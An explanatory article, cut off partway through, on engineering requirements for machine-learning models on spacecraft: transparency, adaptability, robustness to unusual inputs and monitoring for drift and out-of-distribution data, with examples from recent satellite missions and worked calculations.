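# Requirements for AI Systems Deployed in Space: Transparency, Adaptability, Input Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Monitoring

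## What AI does on spacecraft and why its faults are hard to correct

Artificial intelligence (AI) on spacecraft increasingly means machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples or simulated practice instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. The space industry has long used machine learning on the ground to analyse satellite images and help operators. An onboard model runs on the spacecraft itself, where it may discard useless pictures before they take up radio time, describe a coastline in words, or turn a satellite toward a target. Nobody can reach the hardware to repair it, and contact with the ground is brief or delayed, so a wrong output can do damage before any engineer knows of it and, in the worst case, end the mission. How well operators cope with such faults depends on four properties of the model and the system around it: transparency, adaptability,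 robustness to unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, and monitoring for conditions outside those that the engineers tested.

### Uses in orbit and on Mars

Satellites take more pictures than they can send down, and many of those pictures show mostly cloud. Phi-Sat-1, a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite launched in 2020, carried a model that discarded cloudy images before transmission. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) lists Phi-Sat-1 as an early example of computing in orbit. Its recent example is Starcloud-1, a satellite with Nvidia H100 processors, a type of chip used in data centres on the ground.

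Mars rovers use onboard AI because distance delays communication with Earth. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) describes how NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance use machine vision, hazard assessment and autonomous navigation to cross rough ground and pursue scientific targets. "AI" has a broad meaning there that includes hand-written rules as well as trained models.

In 2026 Loft Orbital's satellite YAM-9 answered questions about its own pictures in ordinary language. It had reached orbit on 28 November 2025, according to the company's *YAM-9* (2025). The satellite runs NAVI-Orbital, software that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Loft Orbital developed around Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google DeepMind. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and produces text. Its vision part cuts the image into patches and converts them into numerical codes. Its language part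 processes those codes together with the instruction and generates an answer one fragment at a time. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) dates the software's first run in orbit to 16 April 2026 and describes it as the first known run of any vision-language model in orbit.

NAVI-Orbital is attractive because operators can retask a satellite quickly by editing a prompt. Previously, to make a satellite recognise a new kind of feature, they had to write command sequences, revalidate the onboard software and send up new programs. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports an accuracy of 88.2 percent on some 7,960 images, sorted into categories such as beach, mountain and residential area, but the researchers measured that on the ground. By July 2026 the satellite had made two live captures, enough to show that the software runs in orbit but too few to give an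 error rate there. The researchers' paper had not yet gone through peer review.

*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a test on IMAGIN-e, a computing payload in orbit, of a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that engineers then adapt to particular tasks. A power fault in the imager prevented live pictures during the testing window, so the team sent up test images, ran the model on them, and checked that the outputs matched those obtained on the ground. This is good evidence that the processor and software worked, but it doesn't show how the model would handle images from a working camera in orbit.

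Neural networks, models built from layers of simple connected units, have also begun to control a satellite's attitude, the direction in which it points. On 30 October 2025, one turned the nanosatellite InnoCube. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as the first of its kind in orbit.

The consequences of an error vary widely across these tasks. A cloud filter that makes an error loses a picture, but a model that controls attitude can turn the solar panels away from the Sun. If the satellite then runs out of power, it can no longer receive commands to fix the problem.

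### What separates a spacecraft from a data centre

Engineers can correct a misbehaving model on a spacecraft only as far as the radio link allows. In a data centre, they could inspect the machine, swap a processor, or load an older version and try again within the hour. Satellites in low orbit pass over a ground station quickly, and InnoCube's passes lasted about 12 minutes at most. In the early weeks of the experiment, the satellite could not yet execute stored lists of commands, so the team had to operate it live during those passes. One part of the planned controller, which used magnetic coils to slow the satellite's reaction wheels, needed manoeuvres of more than 2,000 seconds (over half an hour). This was too long to test in any pass, so Djebko and colleagues went ahead with the rest of the controller alone. Even after stored commands became available, safety and power limits capped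 each experiment at 15 minutes.

Farther from Earth, the link lasts longer but the delay grows. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. At the longest delay, an operator who spots a hazard in a rover's picture is looking at a scene 22 minutes old, and the command to stop takes another 22 minutes to arrive.

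Hardware also limits which models a spacecraft can run. The board that controls InnoCube's attitude has a 40-megahertz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory, far less than a modern phone, and the network that steered the satellite had three hidden layers of 64 units each. Some satellites, such as Starcloud-1, carry data-centre chips, but they still have to generate all their own power and shed all their heat. Engineers therefore often compress a model before flight, for instance by deleting connections (pruning) or storing its numbers with less precision (quantisation). ECSS, the body through which ESA, national agencies and European industry develop common space standards, advises engineers in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) to repeat the evaluation after compression, because accuracy can drop. Published accuracy figures may come from a model that differs from the one that flies.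 Radiation can then change the model again by flipping bits in the memory that stores it.

Real training data are also scarce. A team training a model for a new satellite camera has no pictures from that camera in orbit, because the satellite has not launched. ECSS notes that real data are rarely available in space projects, either for this reason or because their owners consider them sensitive, so teams use substitutes. A simulator can generate as much data as a team wants, but the gap between its output and reality is hard to measure. Real equipment in a laboratory gives more faithful readings, but slowly, and without the temperatures and light of space. The InnoCube team trained its satellite's controller entirely in simulation, with measured sensor noise and deliberately varied physical properties. Even so, after launch the satellite proved far more magnetic than expected, enough to disturb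 its rotation. The engineers had to estimate the effect from telemetry (the measurements of its own state that a spacecraft sends to the ground) and compensate for it.

### Training, data distribution and the operational design domain

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, engineers give it examples with known answers, such as images labeled "cloudy" or "clear". A training program compares each output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning, which produced InnoCube's controller, uses scores instead of known answers. The model acts in a simulator, a formula scores the result (high for a satellite that settles on its target, low for one that drifts away), and training adjusts the parameters so that the model chooses actions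 that score better.

Before training a model, engineers set aside part of the data for tuning and testing it. ECSS gives 80 percent for training, 10 for tuning and 10 for the final test as a common split for small data sets. It recommends using the test data only once, so that the score reflects examples that played no role in building the model. The parameters then usually stay frozen, and in 2024 ECSS considered it unlikely that spacecraft would train models on board in the near future. Freezing has the advantage that the same input always gives the same output, but it also means that the model repeats its mistakes until someone sends up a correction.

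The test score applies only to inputs that resemble the test data in kind and in proportion. The data distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. Suppose a cloud filter judges 98 percent of ocean images correctly but only 70 percent of snow images, because snow and cloud are both white. If 5 percent of the test images show snow and the rest show ocean, the measured accuracy is 96.6 percent. On a satellite that takes half its images over snow and half over ocean, the same filter's accuracy falls to 84 percent, even though the test included both kinds of image. A gradual shift in these proportions after deployment is one form of drift, and ECSS recommends regularly comparing operational data with the test data to catch it.

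Some inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested the model. They can come from a damaged lens, an instrument setting that nobody tried, or an object that appears in none of the training images. Neural networks tend to do well on inputs that fall between their training examples but badly on inputs outside that range, which Djebko and colleagues give as a reason for varying the satellite's properties during training. Worse, the output for an OOD input looks like any other output. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "cloudy" and "clear" will return one of them even for a picture of static.

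The operational design domain (ODD) is the engineers' written statement of the conditions in which they intend to use the model, such as a span of brightness levels, a set of permitted backgrounds and limits on rotation speed. A team can compare its data with the ODD to find gaps, and ECSS singles out corner cases and worst cases for special attention. The ODD can differ from the training distribution. For example, a docking camera's ODD might allow any Sun angle and two backgrounds, black sky or the bright Earth. The training images may cover every angle and both backgrounds but include no picture of a low Sun over the bright Earth. An input with that combination is within every written limit but is still out-of-distribution. A range check on each condition is easy and worthwhile, but it cannot replace a comparison with the data.

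### Four questions about a failing model

If the cloud filter above began to discard clear pictures of snowfields, operators couldn't see the mistake because those pictures would never reach the ground. They would see only that fewer polar images arrived, which could as easily mean bad weather. No person looks at everything the model receives and produces, so a monitoring component has to check its inputs or outputs during operation and raise an alarm when it meets data unlike what it was trained on.

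Once the operators suspect the filter, they want to know why it failed. Snow could explain the gap in coverage, but a degraded lens, a flipped bit in the stored model, a changed exposure setting or mislabelled training images could produce much the same gap, and each needs a different remedy. With a conventional program, an engineer could read the code and look for the faulty rule. According to ECSS, inspecting the code makes no sense for many of the more complex models, because their behaviour comes from the parameters. Transparency means that operators have enough information about the model and its decisions to find the cause. On a spacecraft, much of that information is available only if somebody arranged before the failure to record it and send it to the ground.

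Diagnosing a model's fault is of little use if operators cannot change the model to correct it. Adaptability is the capacity to change a deployed model safely when its environment, its hardware or the threats against it change. Making the change safely is the harder part. A replacement has to be sent over the same narrow link, fit in the same memory and preserve whatever the old model did well. A correction that improves results over snow is not worth making if it spoils them over desert.

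The filter's failure on snow is a problem of robustness, the capacity to withstand unusual inputs. ECSS defines two kinds. Local robustness means that similar inputs produce equivalent outputs, so a little sensor noise does not change "clear" to "cloudy". Global robustness means that the system still performs its function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Some unusual inputs are deliberate. A person who wants to hide an object from a satellite can cover it with a pattern chosen to mislead the model, and a filter that copes with snow may still fail against such a pattern.

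### Where the four appear in published frameworks

Two documents from the space sector address these questions in different terms. The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that gives technical advice on government space programmes, released the first version of its framework in April 2020 and revised it in May 2021. According to the revision, *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (Slingerland and Perry, 2021), users can trust a system when they have justified confidence that its algorithm meets their objectives, in a way they can understand, for as long as it operates. The amount of trust a system requires depends on how critical its function is to the mission, how complex the algorithm is and how much autonomy it has. The framework lists attributes that engineers can test before deployment, and adds monitoring and control for use afterwards.

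The ECSS handbook (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A) was published on 15 November 2024. It covers a model's development from data collection to testing of the complete system, and draws on work in aviation, where a large standards group has worked on certifying learning systems since 2019.

| Requirement | Slingerland and Perry | ECSS |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Interpretability: how well a user can understand what led to an output | Explainability; records of where data came from and how engineers chose the model |
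| Adaptability | No separate attribute; a model that loses trust in operation goes back for an update or replacement | Maintainability: improving a system while it still meets its unchanged requirements |
| Robustness to inputs | Stability for routine inputs; adversarial robustness for deliberately misleading ones | Local and global robustness; tests with noise, OOD inputs and adversarial examples |
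| Monitoring | Uncertainty estimates that flag unfamiliar inputs; monitoring of data and performance; control to interrupt the system | Checks for drift; OOD detection; a "safety cage" of rules and fallback functions around the model |

The fit is imperfect. Adaptability has the least support of the four, at least as a property engineers could measure before launch. Control concerns the response to an alarm as much as the alarm itself. Slingerland and Perry also list items that the four leave out, which are familiarity (how well users can predict what the system will do), fairness, and careful specification of the data and the objective. Their example for the objective is a satellite tasked with collecting as many images as possible. It neglects targets far from where it is pointing, however important they are, because the objective doesn't account for priority. An OOD monitor would not flag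 this, since every input is ordinary and the model is doing what its training rewarded.

Neither document is binding. Slingerland and Perry recommend best practices, and the European handbook gives guidelines, which distinguishes it from an ECSS standard. The handbook also excludes category A, the most critical class of software. ECSS explains that existing software-quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not systems that learn, and that in 2024 neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished a standard for engineering and qualifying AI. The grouping into transparency, adaptability, robustness and monitoring is therefore a way to organize what these frameworks contain, and no standard found so far prescribes it. Each project must still define its own standards, including which tests an onboard model must pass before it flies.

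## Transparency: finding out why an onboard model failed

An onboard model that passed every test before launch can still fail in flight. Operators have to work out why from the data the spacecraft recorded and sent back. Two NASA investigations illustrate how much the answer depends on those records, although neither was about a neural network.

Ingenuity, a small helicopter on Mars, suffered severe rotor damage on its 72nd flight, and pictures of the damage reached Earth six days later. "You don't have any black boxes or eyewitnesses," its first pilot, Håvard Grip, said when NASA described the inquiry. Several scenarios fitted the data, but the investigators judged it most likely that the ground had too little texture for the navigation system, which tracked visual features on it.

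Voyager 1's engineers could read the contents of the faulty memory, so they could be more definite about the cause than Ingenuity's investigators, who had to choose the likeliest of several explanations. The probe had been sending unreadable data since November 2023. NASA (2024) reported that on 3 March the team noticed activity from one section of a computer that differed from the rest of the unreadable stream. According to *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*, the team had sent a command that prompted this computer to return a readout of its memory, including its program code. *We finally know why NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft stopped communicating* reports that the readout confirmed corruption in about 3 percent of the memory.

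### What the spacecraft has to record

Spacecraft already carry fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) software, which typically compares measurements such as voltage or temperature with fixed limits and starts a prepared response when one falls outside them. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), which proposes a checking system for AI on small satellites, points out that FDIR deals with hardware and cannot examine an AI model's command before the spacecraft carries it out. The same gap makes diagnosis harder, because a log of voltages does not contain the picture that a cloud filter received or the score that it gave.

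ECSS therefore advises teams to plan the logging of a model's results very early in the design. When a safety cage (the rules and fallback functions around a model) rejects an output, the handbook suggests recording the inputs and outputs of both the model and the cage. It also recommends keeping the original model and stable intermediate versions, in addition to the compressed one that flies. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, want confidence levels to reach the ground with each alert as well. A checksum, a short number that changes if the stored parameters change, costs almost nothing to add. Together these make a reasonable minimum:

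| Record | What operators can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and checksum | Whether the right model was running, and whether its stored parameters had changed |
| Inputs | Whether the sensor delivered sensible data, and how a copy of the model on the ground handles the same data |
| Outputs and confidence | What the model produced, and whether its score was near the dividing line |
| Inputs and outputs of the safety cage | Whether the cage was right to step in |
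| Values from just before the fault | Whether the trouble came suddenly or built up |
| Processor load, memory use and numerical errors | Whether the computer was at fault rather than the model |

The values from just before a fault are the hardest to get, because nobody knows when the fault will come. Engineers solve this with a rolling buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new measurement overwrites the oldest, so it always holds the last few minutes of data. When an alarm goes off, the software copies the block to permanent storage before new data replaces it. Without the buffer, the log would start at the alarm, and a sensor that had been drifting for five minutes would look the same as one that failed suddenly.

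Such a buffer takes little memory when it stores telemetry. Sixteen channels, at four bytes per value and one value per second, fill 38,400 bytes in ten minutes, or about 15 percent of the 256 kilobytes on InnoCube's attitude board. But a camera that takes a one-megabyte picture every second would fill 600 megabytes in the same time, so the buffer for an image model may have to be limited to the last few frames.

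The radio link limits what reaches the ground. ECSS calls the transfer of large amounts of data from space extremely expensive and suggests selecting compact indicators that are still detailed enough for an investigation. Examples are a histogram of the inputs, a count of missing values, and a measure of how close the outputs came to the cage's limits. A histogram can show that pictures have been getting darker for a month, but reproducing a wrong answer requires the complete input, so the spacecraft has to send down at least a few of those too.

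*Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Phillips, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes alerts designed for Delfi Twin, a small satellite mission with a very limited downlink. The software predicts the temperatures of the battery, the outer panels and the processor, subtracts each prediction from the measurement, and opens an alert when the difference is large or persistent. The alert packet lists the affected part, the start and end of the event, the size and direction of the deviation, the evidence that opened the alert, and the reason it closed. It does not name a cause, because Phillips leaves diagnosis to the operators. On a small development board, the program used less than 58 kilobytes of storage and 3.5 kilobytes of working memory, and took about 0.6 milliseconds per sample. In simulated telemetry, it detected all 36 events that warranted an alert,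 as long as the temperature predictions suited the simulated satellite.

### Separating a sensor fault, a model fault and corrupted memory

If a cloud filter rejects a clear picture and the log contains the picture, the score and the model version, the operators can run the picture through a copy of the same version on the ground. Since the model is frozen, a different result on the ground suggests a problem with the spacecraft's computer. A flipped bit may have changed the parameters, or the processor may be faulty. The operators can request a checksum for each block of parameters and download only the block that doesn't match, rather than all 8 megabytes of a model with two million four-byte parameters. They have to allow for small rounding differences between processors, so it helps to have compared outputs while everything was working properly, as the IMAGIN-e team did with its test images.

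If the ground copy repeats the mistake, the model stored onboard is probably intact, and the next thing to check is the picture. A damaged lens or a wrong exposure setting will usually show up in other pictures from the same camera. If the picture is fine, the fault is in the model. The operators can run the original, uncompressed version on the same picture to see whether the error came from compression or from training.

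Faulty readings are harder to recognise in telemetry than in a picture, because a number can be wrong and still look ordinary. For example, a stuck sensor repeats a single value, which may be well inside the permitted range and so pass a limit check. *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) deals with such faults in the accelerometers and rotation sensors of the Astrone KI spacecraft. The spacecraft's AI is meant to detect the stuck value as soon as it occurs, with conventional FDIR as a backup if the AI misses it.

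Phillips's alerts are also ambiguous, because a gap between the predicted and measured temperatures can come from a broken thermometer, an overheating battery or a bad prediction. Neighbouring sensors help to distinguish a broken thermometer from an overheating battery, because real heat spreads. Phillips found that small, lasting prediction errors could build up into false alerts that did not clear. When the software adjusted its predictions, false alerts fell to nearly the normal level in the tested scenarios. However, this adjustment can also hide a real fault, so Phillips wants it to have fixed bounds, stop during an apparent anomaly, and be visible to operators.

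### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

Replaying an input can show that the model made the mistake, but not what in the input led to it. For some models, operators can find the cause by reading the model itself. ECSS calls such models interpretable. Its examples include linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and decision trees, which apply a chain of yes-or-no tests. If a tree rejects every picture that is very bright and has few sharp edges, an operator can trace a wrongly rejected picture of a snowfield through the tests and see which ones led to the mistake.

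Nobody can read a neural network with millions of parameters in this way. "Explainability", in the handbook's usage, covers the methods that make such a model easier to understand. Most of them work after training:

- A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. For the snowfield it might highlight a bright slope, but it wouldn't show whether the slope's whiteness or its smoothness was to blame.
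- A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one. To explain a single decision, software makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are informative only where the imitation is close.
- A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output: the filter would have kept this picture if it had been 10 percent darker. There are usually several such changes, and some of them may be physically impossible.
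- Shapley values divide the output among the inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a team among its members.

To calculate a Shapley value, imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the output rises when a given input arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of those rises. For input $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs,

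$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a group of inputs already present, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Take a model that gives a motor an anomaly score from its temperature and its current. With both at their usual values, the score is 0.1. The unusual temperature alone raises it to 0.4, the unusual current alone raises it to 0.3, and the two together raise it to 0.9. There are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

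$$\phi_{\text{temperature}}=\tfrac12(0.4-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.3)=0.45$$

$$\phi_{\text{current}}=\tfrac12(0.3-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.4)=0.35$$

The contributions add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Shapley values are attractive because they leave no part of the score unexplained. Alone, the temperature adds 0.3 and the current adds 0.2, but the remaining 0.3 appears only when both are unusual. The formula splits this remainder equally between them. An operator who sees 0.45 and 0.35 therefore cannot tell that the combination mattered, although a motor that is hot and draws too much current may have a different fault from one that is merely hot.

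The result also depends on which value somebody chooses as "usual" for an absent input. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible group of inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each added input. Sixteen telemetry channels give 65,536 groups, so software normally estimates the values from a sample. Even an exact calculation would explain only the model's score, not whether the inputs were correct, so the temperature would still get its 0.45 if the thermometer were broken.

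ECSS warns that each of these methods gives only a partial understanding of a model's behaviour and has its own limits. Most of them don't need to run on the spacecraft. A team on the ground can use the logged input and the exact model version to compute several kinds of explanation and check whether they agree. The spacecraft needs to produce an explanation itself only if that explanation must influence what it does or sends next.

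### Explaining reaction-wheel faults on board

Capelli and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bologna, developed a method that they argue is light enough for this purpose. They applied it to reaction wheels, which are driven by motors and turn a satellite by changing speed. Their data came from an ESA Earth-observation mission with four wheels and four measurements per wheel, or 16 channels in all. They divided the data into windows of 16 consecutive samples.

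The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It has about two million parameters and converts each window of 256 values into 256 more abstract ones. The team trained it only on normal data, some 850,000 windows, so it rebuilds unusual behaviour poorly. The size of the rebuilding error is the anomaly score. The team set the alarm threshold to keep false alarms below one in a thousand normal windows.

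An alarm by itself only tells operators that something is unusual. To add a description, the researchers examine the numbers inside the network at the layer that does the compression, and derive from them what they call a "peephole":

1. They reduce the data entering that layer to 50 numbers, keeping the combinations that the layer's weights amplify most.
2. They group typical sets of these numbers into 50 clusters. A new window then gets a probability of belonging to each cluster.
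3. From labelled examples, they count how often each kind of fault occurs in each cluster, and combine these frequencies with the probabilities.

Suppose a window belongs to cluster A with probability 0.7 and to cluster B with probability 0.3. If 90 percent of the examples in A and 10 percent of those in B were sudden steps, the label "step" receives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

To test detection, the team corrupted normal data in five ways: random noise, a constant offset, a single spike, a step, and a change to the signal's frequency pattern. Detection was almost perfect, as measured by the probability that a normal window scores lower than a faulty one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The value was 1 for all five kinds of fault when they affected all 16 channels, but one of the values fell to 0.97 when the fault affected only one wheel.

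The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. When a fault affected all channels, the peepholes separated most kinds of fault but partly confused the frequency alteration with noise and steps. When a fault affected a single wheel, they also tended to confuse offsets with steps. They identified the faulty wheel well for spikes and noise but were strongly biased toward wheel 0 for the other three kinds, so operators who trusted the label could have spent days investigating a healthy wheel.

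Capelli and colleagues see finding this bias as a benefit of the method, and attribute the bias to the autoencoder. That's plausible, but the clustering steps could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The only evidence from real faults is one anomaly that experts had found in the test data. Its peepholes indicated an offset or a step, which matched the telemetry. But "offset" describes the shape of a signal, and a shifted sensor or a motor under extra load could produce that shape, so the operators would still have to find the cause.

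### The robotic arm and the complacent operator

A correct alert, even with an explanation, helps only if somebody acts on it. MDA Space and the consultancy Critical Systems Labs have been studying this problem for a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. On the ground, fixed rules and human operators already check the arm's telemetry for signs of failure, and the companies want to add an AI model as another check. The model would also run on the ground, but people would rely on its alerts much as they would on those from an onboard monitor.

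The standards for certifying safety-related space software don't account for machine learning. In *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025) describe the safety case they are building instead, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. They start from the principle that a system should be less risky with the AI than without it. One branch of the argument covers limits on what the AI can do, and another covers the net reduction in risk. They then divide the claim that the AI reduces risk into cases, such as an anomaly that the AI detects and one that it misses.

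The argument also includes "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. The team has to answer each one with evidence or openly leave it unresolved. One defeater in *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) is that operators may become desensitised to the AI's reports because too many are false alarms. The paper also identifies the risk of complacency, where operators leave the watching to the AI. Even an AI that rarely errs can then do harm if it misses a fault that the operators would have caught. The team develops the argument alongside the system so that a defeater can still change the design.

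So far, this account explains how complacency could arise and draws support from a literature review, but it does not measure complacency in arm operators. Early tests of the AI give some reason for caution. In one series, the engineers altered recordings that the model had classed as normal and checked whether it reacted as their rules predicted. Four of the five rules with published results cover changes that should not affect the model's verdict, such as a shift of one second. The fifth covers adding enough random outliers that the model should report an anomaly. For each rule, 30 of 150 tests failed, even with the best models.

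A second series combined different operating conditions. In the largest set, of 3,970 cases, the models passed 96.6 percent. They detected 96.7 percent of the anomalies but recognised only 50 percent of the normal cases as normal. Since the overall pass rate is almost the same as the detection rate, the set must have contained very few normal cases. The smallest set had none, since the models passed all 21 cases but the slides give 0 percent for recognising normal cases. These preliminary figures therefore provide little evidence about false alarms, on which the desensitisation argument depends.

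### Whether explanations create trust

Many engineers hope that explanations will lead operators to trust AI systems. An early paper, *Sensor Artificial Intelligence and its Application to Space Systems* (2020), argued that people need to understand an AI system's decisions in order to trust it, even though it may perform adequately without that understanding. Prospective users seem to agree. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* describes a survey with 25 respondents from a group of 123, most of them with experience as astronauts or in simulated missions on Earth. The respondents strongly valued explainability but had only moderate trust in AI, and none wanted it to make decisions fully on its own.

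A survey of this kind shows what people want, but not whether an explanation would change their trust or whether that change would be for the better. To test this, researchers would have to give operators a mixture of correct and false alerts, add explanations to half of the alerts, and count how often the operators accepted the false ones. Higher trust would be a bad result if operators also accepted more errors. The peepholes that leaned toward wheel 0 illustrate this danger, because a specific label can be more convincing than a bare alarm even when the label is wrong.

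Trust can also shift after deployment. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that wrong assumptions about how people work with AI often lead to breakdowns, and that a safety case written at design time may be inadequate in operation. An operations team could check its records for early signs of a change in trust, such as how often operators dismiss an alert without opening the data behind it.

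### Simple models or explained complex ones

ECSS advises teams to try the simplest suitable model first, and to move to a more complex one only if the performance falls short. With a readable model, the calculation itself is the explanation. The packets that Phillips designed contain the same quantities that triggered the alert, so operators don't have to question whether the explanation is faithful. A peephole, by contrast, comes from a separate statistical procedure, which can be wrong even when the detector is right. A readable model can still make errors, as the false alerts from bad temperature predictions show, but they are easier to find.

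Complex models are useful because some faults are visible only in the relations among many measurements. Málek (2025) notes in *Hera AI FDIR* that fixed limits can miss anomalies in which every value stays within its normal range. *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* (2024) explains the move from simpler machine learning to deep networks by their ability to capture more complex features and relations. For images, often no simple model performs nearly as well. Simple models also lose their advantage in transparency as they grow, because nobody can understand the whole of a decision tree with 5,000 branches.

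The choice between a simple model and a complex one should depend on how much better the complex model performs on the same data. The Bologna study does not show this because it includes no simple detector for comparison. Its artificial faults had as much energy as the signal, so a readable method might have caught many of them. For telemetry with a few channels, it seems sensible to use a neural network only after it has been shown to outperform a simpler method. For cameras, where a neural network is hard to avoid, good logs and the ability to replay inputs matter more than any single explanation method. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes an ESA project that combines explainability with security, since an explanation that highlights an irrelevant input can be a sign of tampering.

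Teams can also use both kinds of model together. *Beyond the Black Box* (Manovi, Gallon et al., 2025) proposes an explainable onboard detector that uses conventional FDIR components, and Astrone KI keeps conventional FDIR as its fallback. If the network raises an alarm and the simple check doesn't, operators can first look for a relation among channels that the simple check doesn't cover, or for a fault in the network.

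## Adaptability: correcting a model as the spacecraft and its threats change

Once operators trace a fault to the model, the right correction depends on why the model no longer fits its task. The inputs may have changed, the correct answer to the same input may have changed, or an attacker may have learned to mislead the model.

### Why a deployed model goes out of date

ECSS calls a change in a model's inputs "data drift". Its example is a worn image sensor whose pictures become too dark for a docking program to find its target. Data drift also occurs when the cloud filter receives images with more snow than its test data contained, which can happen when the season or orbit changes.

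The handbook uses "behaviour drift" to mean a change in the relation between an input and the correct output. For example, an attitude controller designed for a full set of engines steers badly once one engine fails. Wear can have a similar effect more gradually. If friction in an old reaction wheel lets only 80 percent of the commanded torque reach the satellite, the correct command for a given pointing error becomes 1.25 times as large. Data drift changes $p(x)$, how often each input $x$ occurs, while behaviour drift changes $p(y\mid x)$, how likely each answer $y$ is to be correct for a given input.

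Unlike wear, attackers respond to corrections. If smugglers hide boats from a ship detector under sheets with a misleading pattern, the operators can retrain the detector on pictures of that pattern, but the smugglers can then print a new one. The operators may therefore have to send updates often and quickly.

### Measuring drift when nobody labels the data

To look for data drift, software compares a window of recent inputs with a reference set, usually the test data. One common method is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works on a single quantity such as the average brightness of each picture. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ reference pictures with brightness $x$ or less, and $G_m(x)$ the same share among the $m$ recent pictures. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

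$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_n(x)-G_m(x)\rvert$$

If both sets come from the same distribution and are reasonably large, $D$ exceeds the following threshold only about 5 percent of the time:

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 1,000 reference pictures and 200 recent ones, the threshold is 0.105. If 30 percent of the reference pictures but 45 percent of the recent ones fall below some brightness level, the gap is at least 0.15 and the software reports drift. With only 20 recent pictures, the threshold rises to about 0.31, so the test could easily miss the same change. A longer window of recent pictures can reveal smaller changes but takes longer to fill.

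The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, but 200 consecutive pictures of one ocean are not. A satellite that has just crossed the Pacific would set off a false alarm, so the window should draw on many orbits, and the reference set should come from a similar season. Testing many quantities also produces false alarms. Sixteen independent telemetry channels, each tested at the 5 percent level, give at least one false alarm in 56 percent of windows. Engineers can set a stricter threshold for each channel, but this makes the test less sensitive.

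A drift alarm can correctly detect a change in the inputs, such as darker pictures, even when the model's accuracy hasn't fallen. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm if the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed. To measure accuracy directly, operators need labels, which are the correct answers for recent inputs. This is easier for an attitude controller, whose telemetry shows whether the satellite reached its target, than for a cloud filter, which gets no such feedback.

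Operators can downlink a random sample of pictures, including some that the filter rejected, and label them by hand. But if the filter's true accuracy is 95 percent, the accuracy measured on 100 pictures typically varies by about 2 percentage points by chance, which would hide a fall to 93 percent. A sample of 1,000 pictures reduces the variation to 0.7 points, but at one megabyte per picture it takes up a gigabyte of downlink.

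*Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a plan for labelling pictures taken by the nanosatellite SpIRIT without sending them to the ground. The satellite records the time and position of each picture, and a "Ground Truth Factory" at the ground station looks up what other satellites or ground observers saw there. It infers whether the picture was cloudy and sends the label back up. Because clouds move, the label's accuracy depends on how closely those observations match the picture in time. The paper presents a design, and its accuracy in flight remains to be shown.

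### Retraining on the ground and sending up the result

Ground teams have fast computers, stored data and people who can label pictures, so they usually do the retraining. The bottleneck is the uplink, which engineers designed for short commands. If a model has $N$ parameters, each stored in $b$ bits, and the uplink carries $R$ bits per second, the upload time is

$$t=\frac{N\,b}{R}$$

Uploading a model with one million 8-bit parameters, or 8 megabits, takes 125 seconds at 64 kilobits per second, well within one eight-minute pass. A model with 25 million 32-bit parameters takes 12,500 seconds, or 27 passes. Error correction and repeated packets add to these times, and routine commands need the same link.

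Ekelund, Vinuesa and colleagues (2024), in *AI in Space for Scientific Missions*, made this calculation for NASA's Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, four spacecraft that study the Earth's magnetic environment. Its uplink carries only 2 kilobits per second, so a contact of 15 to 80 minutes can deliver between 225 kilobytes and 1.2 megabytes. The researchers trained networks on the ground to recognise which region of space a spacecraft is crossing, and then tried to make them smaller:

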